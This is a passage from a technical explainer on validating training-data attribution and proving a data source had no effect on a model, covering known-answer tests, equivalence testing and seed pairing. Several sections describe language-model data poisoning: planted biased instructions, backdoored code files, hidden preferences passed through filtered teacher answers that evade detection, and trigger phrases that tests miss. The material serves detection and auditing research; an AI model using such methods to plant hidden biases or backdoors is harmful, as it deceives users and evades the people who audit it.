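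That study also requires at least eight distinct groups of pairs in both the selection data and the evaluation data. With fewer, it records the result as "not testable" and gives no p-value. Four pairs, for example, can be swapped in only 16 ways, so even a perfect result couldn't get a p-value below 0.0625. An audit of training data could use the same category for sources with too few documents or relevant queries. Otherwise, those sources would appear in the results as having no detectable effect.

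## Tests on data whose effect is known

Influence scores can contain a pattern stronger than chance and still fail to identify a source that had an effect. A known-answer test checks for this failure by computing scores for training data whose effect is already known.

### How a known-answer test works

The test has three steps:

1. Choose a property that only some training examples have. Either add examples with this property or find the ones already in the training set.
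2. Train one model with those examples and one without them, and confirm that the behaviour depends on them.
3. Compute influence scores for queries about the behaviour and check how highly the examples rank.

The newspaper company could write 200 articles praising an invented politician, add them to the training set, and ask the trained model about her. Comparing its answers with those of the model trained without the articles would show their effect.

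Researchers often skip step 2. Panda and colleagues, for instance, mislabeled 20% of a set of handwritten digits and counted how many of the mislabeled images each method ranked near the top. Their f-INE method found about as many as TracIn, and on average did 13.85% better than TRAK and 3.83% better than influence functions. They knew which labels were wrong but did not check how much each one had changed the model. The experiment therefore tests how well the methods find mistakes in the data, which may differ from how well they find effects on the model.

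### Precision, recall and the miss rate

Precision is the share of a method's selected examples that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant examples that the method selects, and the miss rate is 1 minus the recall. If 1,000 articles affected an answer and all of a method's top ten are among them, the precision is 100%, the recall is 1% and the miss rate is 99%.

Precision matters for identifying an influential article, but a claim that a source had no effect depends on the miss rate, because the evidence for it is that the method didn't flag the source. Suppose half of a company's sources affect a behaviour, and the method wrongly flags 5% of the sources that don't. If it misses 20% of the sources that have an effect, then 17% of the unflagged sources have one. If it misses 70%, the figure is 42%, only 8 points below the 50% the company started with, so the company would learn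 very little from a source not being flagged.

Showing that a method has a low miss rate takes many planted sources. If a method finds all of 20 planted sources, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 5%, it must find all of 59. Several sources can be planted in one training run if they concern unrelated behaviours, such as answers about 20 different invented politicians.

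The planted sources also have to resemble the source the claim is about, especially in the size of their effect. Articles that move a model's answers by 40 percentage points are easier to detect than an archive that moves them by one point. The company could plant sets of 1,000, 100 and 10 articles, measure each set's effect by retraining, and report the smallest effect that the scores reliably detect.

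### A controlled test on grammar

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) carried out all three steps on language models with the GPT-2 design, trained from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. They compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, three of the scoring methods described earlier.

They chose four features of English grammar:

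- "There" with a quantifier: "There are few cars" is correct, but "There are all cars" isn't.
- Reflexive pronouns: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Question word order (the paper calls these wh-island effects): "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
- Negative polarity items, which are words that usually need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".

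For each feature, they used a parser to find the training sentences that contained it and trained a second model without those sentences. They then tested both models on pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. A model got a pair right if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

For the scoring step, the researchers kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They ranked training sentences by how much more influence each had on the correct sentence than on the incorrect one, and measured how many of the top ten contained the feature. These are the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

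| Feature | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Best top-ten precision | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| Question word order | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |

Precision was highest for the feature where removing the sentences had the least effect. The filtered model still got 91.3% of the "there" pairs right, perhaps because the filter had missed some sentences. Only 68 to 87 of the 1,000 pairs can have gone from right to wrong, so the 86% figure comes from a small and possibly unusual group.

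Some of the pairs may also have changed by chance. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and the full and filtered models started from the same weights but were trained on their data in different orders. In the smallest models, removing the sentences with reflexives raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%, so any pair that went from right to wrong in those models is doubtful evidence that the removed sentences had taught them anything. The researchers' conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with stricter rules about how clearly a model had to prefer the correct sentence. This reduces the concern but isn't a substitute for training with more seeds.

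The keyword search is BM25, a standard method that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query and never uses the model. It scores perfectly on reflexives because every correct answer contains a word like "himself". When certain words identify the correct answers, a method can score perfectly without measuring influence.

For a claim about a whole source, the average score of the removed sentences is more informative than the top ten. In most combinations of feature, method and model size, sentences with the feature had a higher average than the rest of the corpus. The exceptions were negative polarity items scored by gradient similarity, and reflexives scored by gradient similarity or K-FAC. At the two larger training sizes, removing the sentences with reflexives lowered accuracy to 50% or less. An auditor who looked only at K-FAC averages could therefore overlook sentences whose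 removal lowers accuracy.

K-FAC nevertheless had the best top-ten precision on all four features. A method can evidently rank a few relevant sentences very highly even when the average for all the relevant sentences is unremarkable.

The researchers also gave the methods some help by ranking sentences using both a correct sentence and an incorrect one for comparison. For reflexives and negative polarity items, rankings based only on the correct sentence were not sufficient. The newspaper company can make the same kind of comparison, because each of its political questions comes with a favourable and an unfavourable answer. An auditor investigating a single surprising answer may have nothing to compare it with.

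### The same test on facts

Sindlinger and colleagues then tested models on a benchmark of 7,731 facts, such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", each phrased in three ways with a list of possible answers. They counted a model as correct on a fact only if it ranked the right answer highest for all three phrasings. Because the openly licensed corpus contained few of these facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

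They tested only facts whose two entities (Warsaw and Poland, for example) appeared together in at least ten sentences. For the facts the full model knew, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless that entity was so common that this would have deleted a large part of the corpus.

| | Openly licensed corpus | Wikipedia |
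|---|---|---|
| Facts with enough support | 601 | 3,221 |
| Known by the full model | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Known by the filtered model | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Known by the full model but not the filtered one | 52 facts | 261 facts |
| Best top-ten precision | 35% | 26% |

The Wikipedia percentages mean that the full model got about 660 facts right and the filtered model 557. The filtered model lost 261 of the original 660, so it must have kept about 400 and gained nearly 160 others. The researchers suggest that deleting a wrong answer such as "Warsaw" makes it easier to choose "Prague" for the Czech Republic. Chance differences between the two training runs could also explain some of the gains. If so, they would explain some of the losses too, which would make the known answers for facts less certain than those for grammar.

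The precision of 26% is low partly because the scoring rule was stricter than the removal rule. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both entities and many that mentioned just one, but they counted a sentence as a hit only if it mentioned both. Some of the sentences counted as errors were therefore ones whose removal had helped to establish the effect.

The sampling had the opposite bias. To save compute, the researchers scored only the removed sentences for each fact and 5 million sentences from the rest of the corpus. This left out many sentences that might have ranked in the top ten, so precision on the full corpus would probably have been lower.

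None of these precision figures gives a miss rate. If 50,000 of the 5 million scored sentences contained a grammatical feature, a perfect top ten would include 0.02% of them. Earlier work by Ruis and colleagues came closer to measuring recall. They used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. An auditor who found no supporting document in the top 500 would therefore have only weak evidence that the training set contained none.

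### Whether the indirect examples are errors

Sindlinger and colleagues also examined the sentences that K-FAC ranked highly but that lacked the property in question. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Others contained just the relation, such as "capital of" with a different country. For grammar, most of the sentences without the feature contained something related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but links "the boy" to a masculine pronoun.

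Some of these sentences probably did influence the model. To answer "Paris" correctly, a model has to learn what sort of name Paris is and how common it is, and it can learn this from sentences that never mention France. Sentences with one entity are also far more common than sentences with both. The retraining in step 2 shows that the model needed the removed sentences, but the model may have needed the others too.

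Other high scores seem to be artifacts of the method. The researchers found that 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight. If so, these scores reflect sentence length more than the effect of removing the sentence.

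Previous results are mixed on whether models learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two studies in which models learned a construction after researchers had removed every direct example of it. They also cite one in which researchers inserted invented words into the training data, and models learned from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

Retraining could settle the question for this model. The researchers could train one model without a large number of the high-scoring sentences that name only Paris, train another without an equal number of randomly chosen sentences that name only Paris, and compare how well the two models know what country Paris is in. Until someone does this, the 66% can't be treated as an error rate or as a discovery about how models learn facts.

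It is safer to assume that indirect influence exists when assessing a claim that a data source had no effect. Even if the newspaper company finds no articles about a politician in its archive, what the model learned about her party from the archive could still have affected its answers about her.

### Planted instructions, articles and code

Planting data avoids the need to find every natural example. In their Llama-3.1-8B experiment, Panda and colleagues added the 50 biased instructions per topic to LIMA, a fine-tuning set of about 1,000 examples. Negative responses rose by 40% for Joe Biden and 60% for abortion, compared with a model trained on the clean set. These sizes are rough because each topic had only ten test questions.

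They then ranked all the training examples by influence. Over three training runs, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted Biden instructions on average, compared with 44% for LESS.

These miss rates apply to single examples, and the miss rate for a whole source can be much lower. A random ranking would put about 10 of the 50 instructions in the top 20%, give or take 3. LESS put 22 there on average, and f-INE put more than 30. If the 50 instructions had come from one file, an auditor using either method could have noticed the file by counting how many of its examples ranked highly. The auditor would still have struggled to pick out individual instructions, because about 86% of the examples in f-INE's top 20% were not among the 50.

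The retraining also measured only the combined effect of the planted instructions. Some of the 50 may have had no effect, and a low score for those would be correct. Calculating an exact miss rate for single examples would have required knowing the effect of each one.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier used 3,537 fabricated articles in the style of Wikipedia. Because the facts are made up, it is clear which article supports an answer. They also wrote "anti-documents", which cover the same topic but leave out the fact needed for the answer, making the test much harder for methods that only match topics. Across nine language models, the best standard search method had a recall of 35.0% in its top ten results. A ranker they trained on examples of correct and incorrect matches reached 52.2%.

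This test covers support for an answer, not the effect of removing data, so a high score alone wouldn't make the ranker suitable for testing a claim of no effect. The anti-documents would also be useful in an influence test, because they would show whether a method was responding to a planted fact or only to its topic.

The system with the lowest miss rate, CodeTracer, doesn't compute influence scores. According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026), it starts with insecure code that a model has written, searches the fine-tuning data for code with the same logic, and has a language model judge the 500 closest matches. In tests with a few poisoned files among more than a million others, it missed less than 3% of the poisoned files, and removing the files it found brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

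That removal result is strong evidence that the traced files mattered. But the unsafe patterns in the test are also common in ordinary code, as Help Net Security points out, so the rate of false alarms depends on whether the harmless files contained enough of these patterns. The approach also works only if the training files resemble the output they caused, which is reasonable to expect when a fault is copied from one program to another.

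### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that this training can pass on preferences the answers never mention. In their example, a teacher with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers developed the same preference. They found this effect, which they call subliminal learning, only when the teacher and student had the same base model.

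In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a version that also works between different model families. They had a teacher favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while it answered everyday questions, and they discarded answers that visibly referred to the subject. Students trained on the remaining answers usually developed the same preference, while students trained on a neutral teacher's answers showed almost none of it. The data are suitable for a known-answer test because researchers know from this comparison that the data changed the students' behaviour, and which behaviour changed.

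They then tried to detect the biased answers, but none of the filters in their main comparison flagged more than 6% of the biased teacher's answers, even when a filter's instructions described the hidden preference. The basic filters flagged about as many answers from the neutral teacher, so the few detections may have been false alarms. Students trained on the filtered data still picked up the preference, as did students trained on data that another model had reworded.

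The same kinds of filter had caught every poisoned example in a dataset with an obvious trigger word. A low miss rate on obvious poison is therefore weak evidence of a low miss rate on hidden traits. A company that has tested its method only on planted articles about an invented politician has tested it only on obvious poison. The answers looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, but they did not formally test human reviewers. The change was much easier to see in the trained models. When the researchers asked models about their preferences, an AI judge noticed something wrong in 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a model without the hidden preference.

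Removing data may also fail to reveal its influence. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini models had picked up in fine-tuning, including confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's answers removed the trait, but dropping both the prompts and the answers did not. Those answers therefore had little or no removal effect, even though their content mattered, since changing it changed the behaviour. A company could truthfully report that deleting a file left a trait in place and still be wrong to conclude that the trait didn't depend on the file's contents.

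In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested attribution methods on the Phantom Transfer data. Simple techniques, such as asking a language model to judge each document, can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the text, but the researchers expected more difficulty here because the signal is faint and spread over many answers. One of their methods, GradDiff, is meant to identify the hidden preference without any prior description of it.

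The figures below come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, so they need more caution than the researchers' own. The experiment used 4,000 answers from a biased teacher, each paired with a neutral answer to the same question. GradDiff apparently recovered the themes of all four hidden preferences from answers in which filters had found almost nothing. Its results pointed to British spelling (for the United Kingdom), devotional language (Catholicism), American politics (Reagan) and Soviet history (Stalin).

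A separate method, SwapMagic, chooses which biased answers to replace with their neutral counterparts. Before any replacement, the student named the favoured subject 63% of the time. Replacing 1% of the answers had these effects:

| How the answers were chosen | Rate after replacement |
|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| Language model as judge | 54% |
| At random | 61% |

One percent of 4,000 answers is 40, so the two influence estimation methods that track the training run found answers with far more effect than average. The judge, which reads the text, did only slightly better than random choice.

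But the student still named the subject 31% of the time after SwapMagic's replacements, while students trained entirely on neutral answers almost never did in the original experiments. The 3,960 answers that SwapMagic left in place therefore had a large combined effect, and an auditor would have been wrong to treat everything outside the top 1% as harmless. Barlark also reports that the researchers consider Phantom Transfer an unrealistically favourable test case and that their methods were expensive to run. In an ordinary audit, the auditor would not have a neutral counterpart for each answer or know beforehand that the file contained a hidden preference.

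## Testing whether removing a source changes the model

Known-answer tests show how often a scoring method misses sources that matter, but the newspaper company's claim is about one particular archive. The most direct test is to train models with and without the archive and compare their political answers. This takes a lot of compute, and people often misread the result, because an ordinary significance test can provide evidence of a difference but can't provide evidence that there is none.

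### Why a non-significant result isn't evidence of no effect

Suppose the company trains four pairs of models. In each pair, one model learns from the full training set and the other from the same set without the archive. It then measures the share of each model's political answers that favour the governing party. On average, the share is 0.3 percentage points higher with the archive, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

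These differences can't support a claim that the archive had no effect. A t-test of the hypothesis of no effect gives a p-value of 0.59, and a test of the hypothesis that the archive raised the share by a full point gives 0.26, so differences like these would be unsurprising in either case.

Researchers in other fields also often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from a single psychology journal, and almost all of them based this conclusion on a non-significant result.

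In a deletion experiment, Lee and colleagues found that arithmetic models couldn't learn without worked examples. Models trained without code traces solved 139 of 200 problems, compared with 148 after random deletion. The paper reasonably describes this as near the random result, but there were only three seeds per condition. If the runs were paired by seed, the paired differences would need a standard deviation below about 0.6 problems to show that the loss was under 10 problems. The result therefore isn't evidence that code traces had no effect.

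### The equivalence test

An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. The test starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as a stated margin, and rejects that assumption only if the data provide strong evidence against it. Lakens traces the method to drug research, where a manufacturer may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

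The analyst takes five steps:

1. Name the behaviours that the claim covers, and fix the questions and the scoring rules.
2. Set a margin for each behaviour, and explain why a smaller effect wouldn't matter.
3. Train pairs of models, one with the source and one without it, using the same seed for both.
4. Calculate the difference within each pair, then the 90% confidence interval for the average difference.
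5. Conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

The interval is

average difference ± t · s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of pairs. The multiplier t comes from a standard table and shrinks as n grows. It is 2.35 for four pairs and 1.83 for ten.

Suppose the company set a margin of ±1 point. Its four pairs give an interval from −0.88 to 1.48. That interval includes zero, so it doesn't show a difference. It doesn't show equivalence either, because it extends past 1. Ten pairs with the same average and standard deviation would give an interval from −0.28 to 0.88, which is inside the margin, so the company could conclude that the archive moved the share by less than one point.

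The method is usually called "two one-sided tests" because the same calculation can be done as two tests. One tests whether the effect is below +1 and the other whether it is above −1, and both must be significant at the 5% level. With ten pairs, the p-values are 0.027 and 0.001. With four pairs, they are 0.13 and 0.04, so the company could rule out a fall of a full point but not an equal rise. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

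Lakens combines the equivalence test with the ordinary significance test, which gives four possible outcomes. These examples use a margin of ±1 point:

| Equivalent? | Different from zero? | Example | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 10 pairs, average 0.3, standard deviation 1 | −0.28 to 0.88 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 pairs, average 0.4, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.11 to 0.69 |
| Not shown | Yes | 10 pairs, average 1.2, standard deviation 1 | 0.62 to 1.78 |
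| Not shown | No | 4 pairs, average 0.3, standard deviation 1 | −0.88 to 1.48 |

In the second row, the archive has a real but small effect. The company could truthfully say that the effect is below one point, but saying "no effect" without stating the margin would be false. The third row shows that the archive has an effect, but not that the effect is larger than the margin. Only an interval entirely outside the margin, such as 1.4 to 2.6, would refute the company's claim.

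### Justifying the margin

The margin should be the smallest effect that would matter to the people relying on the claim. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. On a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, researchers treat 9 millimetres as the smallest important difference, because patients start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of the same at roughly that point. No such standard exists for political answers. Even a margin of one percentage point would allow 10,000 answers a month to change sides if a model answers a million political questions a month.

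When nobody can say what effect would matter, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. This would be a bad rule for an audit, because a company could widen its margin by training fewer models. For example, with two pairs of models and a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval extends about 4.5 points to either side of the average. Random variation between seeds is also a poor basis for the margin, because a developer with a less stable training procedure could dismiss larger effects.

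*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows how much the conclusion can depend on the margin. The study compared language models that differ in how they route text between specialised parts of the network. With a margin of 0.02 in the loss, 5 of 10 pairs of designs were equivalent. With a margin of 0.03, all 10 were. To show that the test could detect a real difference, the researchers included another kind of router as a control. Its loss was 0.033 lower than that of the best of these designs, with a 90% interval of 0.025 to 0.041. But the study also reports results for a margin of 0.05, and because the whole interval lies within that margin, the two routers would count as equivalent.

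For the same reason, the analyst has to fix the margin before seeing any results. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) compared two learning rates for fine-tuning language models. On one task the accuracies differed by 0.0084, with an interval from 0.0067 to 0.0101. The interval extends 0.0001 beyond a margin of 0.01 but is well within a margin of 0.02, so an analyst who chose the margin afterwards could have decided whether the test showed equivalence.

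The analyst also needs a separate margin for each behaviour, because an average can hide opposite effects. In another of Knopov and Shvai's comparisons, two training methods for image models differed by 0.006 in average ROC-AUC across five test sets, but the differences on individual test sets ranged from −0.012 to +0.028.

If the company claims that the archive's effect is below the margin on all ten listed behaviours, it needs no correction for multiple testing, because every test has to pass. But if each test has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all ten will pass only 11% of the time. The company would need a correction if it ran 20 tests and published only the successes, because even if all 20 effects were exactly as large as their margins, one test would pass by chance on average.

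### How many pairs to train

If the archive has no effect at all, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is roughly

n = 8.6 · s²/margin²

For the company, the formula gives 8.6 pairs, or 10 to 11 after a correction for small samples. Because the margin is squared in the formula, a margin of half a point would need about four times as many pairs. With four pairs, the company would have only about a 20% chance of showing equivalence even if the archive had no effect.

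The formula is optimistic because it assumes a true effect of zero. If the true effect were 0.3 points, ten pairs would show equivalence a little over 60% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 15.

Knopov and Shvai developed their version of the formula after a published comparison of the two image-model training methods failed to show equivalence. That comparison used two runs per method and a margin of 0.01, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043. They estimate that the comparison had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. An 80% chance would have required about 12 runs per method if the methods were identical, and about 42 if the true difference equalled the observed one. These estimates are rough because two runs give very little information about how much results vary.

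The variation can be estimated from a small pilot, but the estimate is often too low. Knopov and Shvai tested this on 1,000 copies of one small image classifier trained with different seeds. They drew a pilot of five runs for each side of a comparison, used the formula to calculate how many runs were needed, and then drew that many new runs. Although both sides came from the same set of models, the test showed equivalence only 60–66% of the time instead of the intended 80%, because most pilots underestimated the variation. Using a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised the success rate to 78–80% but took about one and a half times as many runs.

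Rare bad runs are a more serious problem because they can let a false claim of no effect pass the test. Suppose removing the archive changes the answers drastically in 1 training run out of 20 and not at all in the others. Ten pairs would include no such run 60% of the time, and the test could then show equivalence with a very narrow interval. Knopov and Shvai recommend checking individual runs for outright failures before averaging, but this doesn't help if the sample contains none.

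Asking each model more questions can't replace training more models. If the company samples 10,000 answers from a model and about half favour the governing party, random sampling alone gives that share a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. More answers would reduce this sampling error, but not the variation between models trained with different seeds.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* reports that two models with the same design but different seeds differed in loss by 0.013, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Each seed had only one run, so the interval can't reflect variation between seeds. The difference is real for those two models but is not evidence about their design. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai, 95% intervals that accounted for the test items but ignored seeds contained the true difference only about 53% of the time when results varied a lot between seeds,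 regardless of the number of runs.

An interval calculated over seeds estimates how much a result would vary across new training runs, but not across new questions, so a result from 40 political questions holds only for those 40. Extending it to political questions in general requires a random sample of such questions and an interval that also accounts for the sampling.

### Removing or replacing the data

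Removing the archive leaves a gap in the training run, and the company has to choose how to fill it:

- It can keep the number of passes through the data the same. The model without the archive then trains for fewer steps, so the comparison mixes the effect of the archive with the effect of less training.
- It can keep the number of steps the same, in which case the model sees the remaining texts more often.
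- It can replace the archive with new text. The result then depends on the replacement as well as on the archive.

Removing a source also changes the proportions of the remaining data. Half the training data in Lee and colleagues' experiment was web text and half was arithmetic. When they removed some of the web text, the share of arithmetic rose from 50% to 57.1%, and the model solved 15 more problems than after random deletion. The larger share of arithmetic could explain the gain, as they point out, so the result doesn't show that the web text was harmful.

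What should replace the archive in training depends on the claim. If the company wants to say that licensing the archive made no difference, it should replace it with whatever it would have used otherwise. If that is another newspaper, similar answers don't show that the archive contributed nothing, since the model could have learned the same things from the replacement.

A third group of models, trained without a random sample of data the same size as the archive, helps separate the effect of the archive from the effect of having less data. This group shouldn't replace the models trained on all the data, because comparing two removals can't detect an effect that all sources share. Shuffling source labels has the same limitation.

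### Sharing seeds within a pair

The two models in a pair should share their starting weights and data order, so that less of the difference between them comes from chance. The variance of the paired differences is

s² = s₁² + s₂² − 2 · r · s₁ · s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the results with and without the archive, and r is the correlation between results from the same seed. If both standard deviations are 1 point and r is 0.5, then s is 1 point, as in the company's example. Without pairing, the same 20 training runs would give an interval from −0.48 to 1.08, which extends past the margin.

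*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that pairing helps only when the paired results are positively correlated. In two of Knopov and Shvai's comparisons the correlations were negative (−0.23 and −0.44), though with only ten pairs each, this could have been chance. If the negative correlations were real, pairing would increase the number of runs needed, in one comparison from 28 to 36.

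A weak correlation between paired runs isn't surprising. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, though this sensitivity faded rapidly as training continued. Two models trained from scratch may therefore have little in common by the end, even if they share a seed and their training data differs by only a few articles. Pairing should help more in fine-tuning or when the source appears late in training. The analyst should report the correlation and, even if it is weak, analyse the runs as pairs if they were trained that way.

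In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually thorough paired experiment. They were testing LoRIF, a method that compresses gradients so that influence scores for large models need less storage. From 1,024 Wikipedia passages, they chose 50 at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one GPT-2 small model on all 1,024 passages and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

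Models with the same seed shared their starting weights, data order and batches. To remove a passage, the researchers deleted it from its batch, leaving seven passages instead of eight, and left every later batch unchanged. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training.

They averaged the removal effects and the influence scores over the same 50 seeds, then compared them. The rank correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, an older method. These scores are clearly better than chance, but even after averaging, they left most of the differences between removal effects unexplained. The experiment tested how well the scores rank single passages, not whether any passage's effect was below a margin. A margin test for one whole source would need far fewer runs. With ten seeds, it would take only 20, ten with the source and ten without.

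### Fixing all the randomness

An analyst can also fix every random choice, so that two runs differ only in the missing data. Tests of MAGIC, whose scores describe a single training run, usually work this way. Lee and colleagues retrained from the same saved checkpoint after removing small sets of text blocks. Over four windows of 100 training steps, MAGIC's predictions had LDS values of 0.86 to 0.99, far higher than in tests that average over seeds. But in a smaller model, extending the window to 400 steps brought the LDS down to −0.08, although the batch size also changed.

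Fixing the randomness removes the noise, so a single pair of runs gives an exact result for that seed. But the result could be different with another seed. Removing the archive could change the answers by 0.1 points with one seed and 2 points with the next, and Lee and colleagues' block rankings barely carried over between runs. A single comparison also gives no standard deviation, so it can't provide a confidence interval.

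Replaying the original training run without the source may be the right comparison when the claim is about one finished model, for example in a dispute over a model already on sale. This requires the developer to have kept the seed, the data order and the software, and the result still depends on how the replay fills the gap left by the removed data. A claim about how the source affects models trained this way in general requires training runs with several seeds.

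Fine-tuning several times from one pretrained model holds the randomness from pretraining constant. Knopov and Shvai point out that this measures a narrower quantity than repeating both pretraining and fine-tuning. If the company fine-tunes ten pairs from the same pretrained model, its interval applies only to new fine-tuning runs from that model.

### Unlisted and rare behaviours

An equivalence test covers only the behaviours on its list, and no list is complete. The archive could leave the model's political answers unchanged but affect how it describes a company, spells a name or responds to an insult. The student models in the Phantom Transfer experiments, which picked up hidden preferences from harmless-looking answers, would have passed any test that left out the subjects of those preferences.

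A test can miss a rare behaviour even when that behaviour is on the list. If none of 3,000 prompts produces it, its true rate could still be about 0.1%, because a behaviour with that rate has a 5% chance of not appearing in 3,000 attempts. At that rate, it would appear about 1,000 times in a million conversations. Lowering this upper limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 prompts with no occurrences. An increase from zero to 0.1% would also lie well within a margin of one percentage point, so tests for dangerous behaviours need a much smaller margin than tests for changes in tone.

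A limit of 0.1% applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose a fine-tuning file trains a model to give wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears. If none of the 3,000 prompts contains the phrase, the model could answer wrongly every time a user types it, and the test would miss it. The analyst can make detection more likely by using distinctive names and phrases from the source in prompts. This would find a trigger that appears openly in the data, but not one that depends on context or an unexpected combination of words.

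### Evidence from smaller models

Developers can't retrain a frontier model to test every source. Li and colleagues call repeated retraining infeasible even for their models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Instead, they trained each finished model for one more step on the highest-ranked examples and measured whether the probability of an answer rose. This is useful for comparing scoring methods, but it measures the effect of training on some texts again. Another step might barely change a model that has already learned everything it can from an archive, even if the model would have been very different without that archive.

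The alternative is to run the removal experiment on small models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different training sets. Models with 57 million parameters generally ranked the training sets much as models with 760 million did, with 1/175 of the compute. On some tasks this held even when the small models did no better than chance. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, matched the large ones less well on two of six tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions.

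These results are encouraging, but the training sets differed far more than a training set does with and without one archive, because six of the ten each came from a single source such as Wikipedia. The largest model was also tiny by current standards. Most importantly, correlation measures whether results have the same order and relative spacing in both models, not whether they are the same size. If every effect were five times larger in the big model, the correlation would be perfect, even though an effect of 0.5 points in the small model would be 2.5 points in the big one.

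Small models can also give the wrong order. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a dataset with a version from which more duplicates had been removed. A model with 125 million parameters did better on the original at one learning rate and better on the other version at a slightly higher one. They explain this with an approximation for one training step:

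change in test loss ≈ −η · b·g + (η²/2) · gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, b is the gradient of the test loss, g is the gradient on the training data, and H is the Hessian of the test loss. At a very low learning rate, the first term determines which dataset is better, but at normal learning rates the second term can outweigh it and reverse the ranking.

Wang and colleagues recommend training small models with a very low learning rate. Across 23 ways of preparing training data, this raised the rank correlation between the small models' results and those of carefully tuned billion-parameter models to above 0.95. The method is useful for choosing between datasets but unsuitable for an equivalence test with a fixed margin. A low learning rate shrinks the effect of all training data, so almost any source's effect would fall within the margin.

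An analyst who has to rely on small models can at least test several sizes to see whether the effect grows. Effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 points at three increasing sizes would all fall within a one-point margin, but they suggest that the effect on the full-size model would exceed it. The analyst should report the sizes tested along with the finding, because no published result shows that a margin met by small models also holds for a frontier model.

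When data enters training late, the developer can test its removal on the full-size model instead of a smaller one. Testing a fine-tuning file requires repeating only the fine-tuning stage, with and without the file. The developer could test an archive added near the end of pretraining in the same way. If the archive was in the data from the start, removing it from only the last stage measures the effect of its last appearance, not of the whole archive.

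### Choosing what to test

Even with small models, an analyst can't test every source on every behaviour. Testing 50 sources with ten seeds each takes 510 training runs if all the sources share the same ten full models. Influence scores take much less compute and can cover thousands of queries, so they can help narrow down which sources and behaviours to test.

There is reasonable evidence that high scores point to data worth testing. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues removed the 128 highest-ranked of 232,585 training passages for each of ten queries and retrained with three seeds. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose by about 0.9 on average. Removing the highest-ranked 1% raised it by 2.9, while removing the lowest-ranked 1% lowered it by 0.7. The lowest-ranked passages had strongly negative scores, and the researchers didn't remove passages with scores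 near zero, so the experiment doesn't show that near-zero passages are safe to ignore.

A source's total influence score is a poor guide to whether it needs testing, because positive and negative scores can cancel and influence-function scores sum to zero over the full training set. The share of a source's examples among the most extreme scores may work better. Lee and colleagues ranked four kinds of arithmetic data by this share and got the same order as when they ranked them by how much deleting each kind damaged the model. However, a random order of the four would match 1 time in 24.

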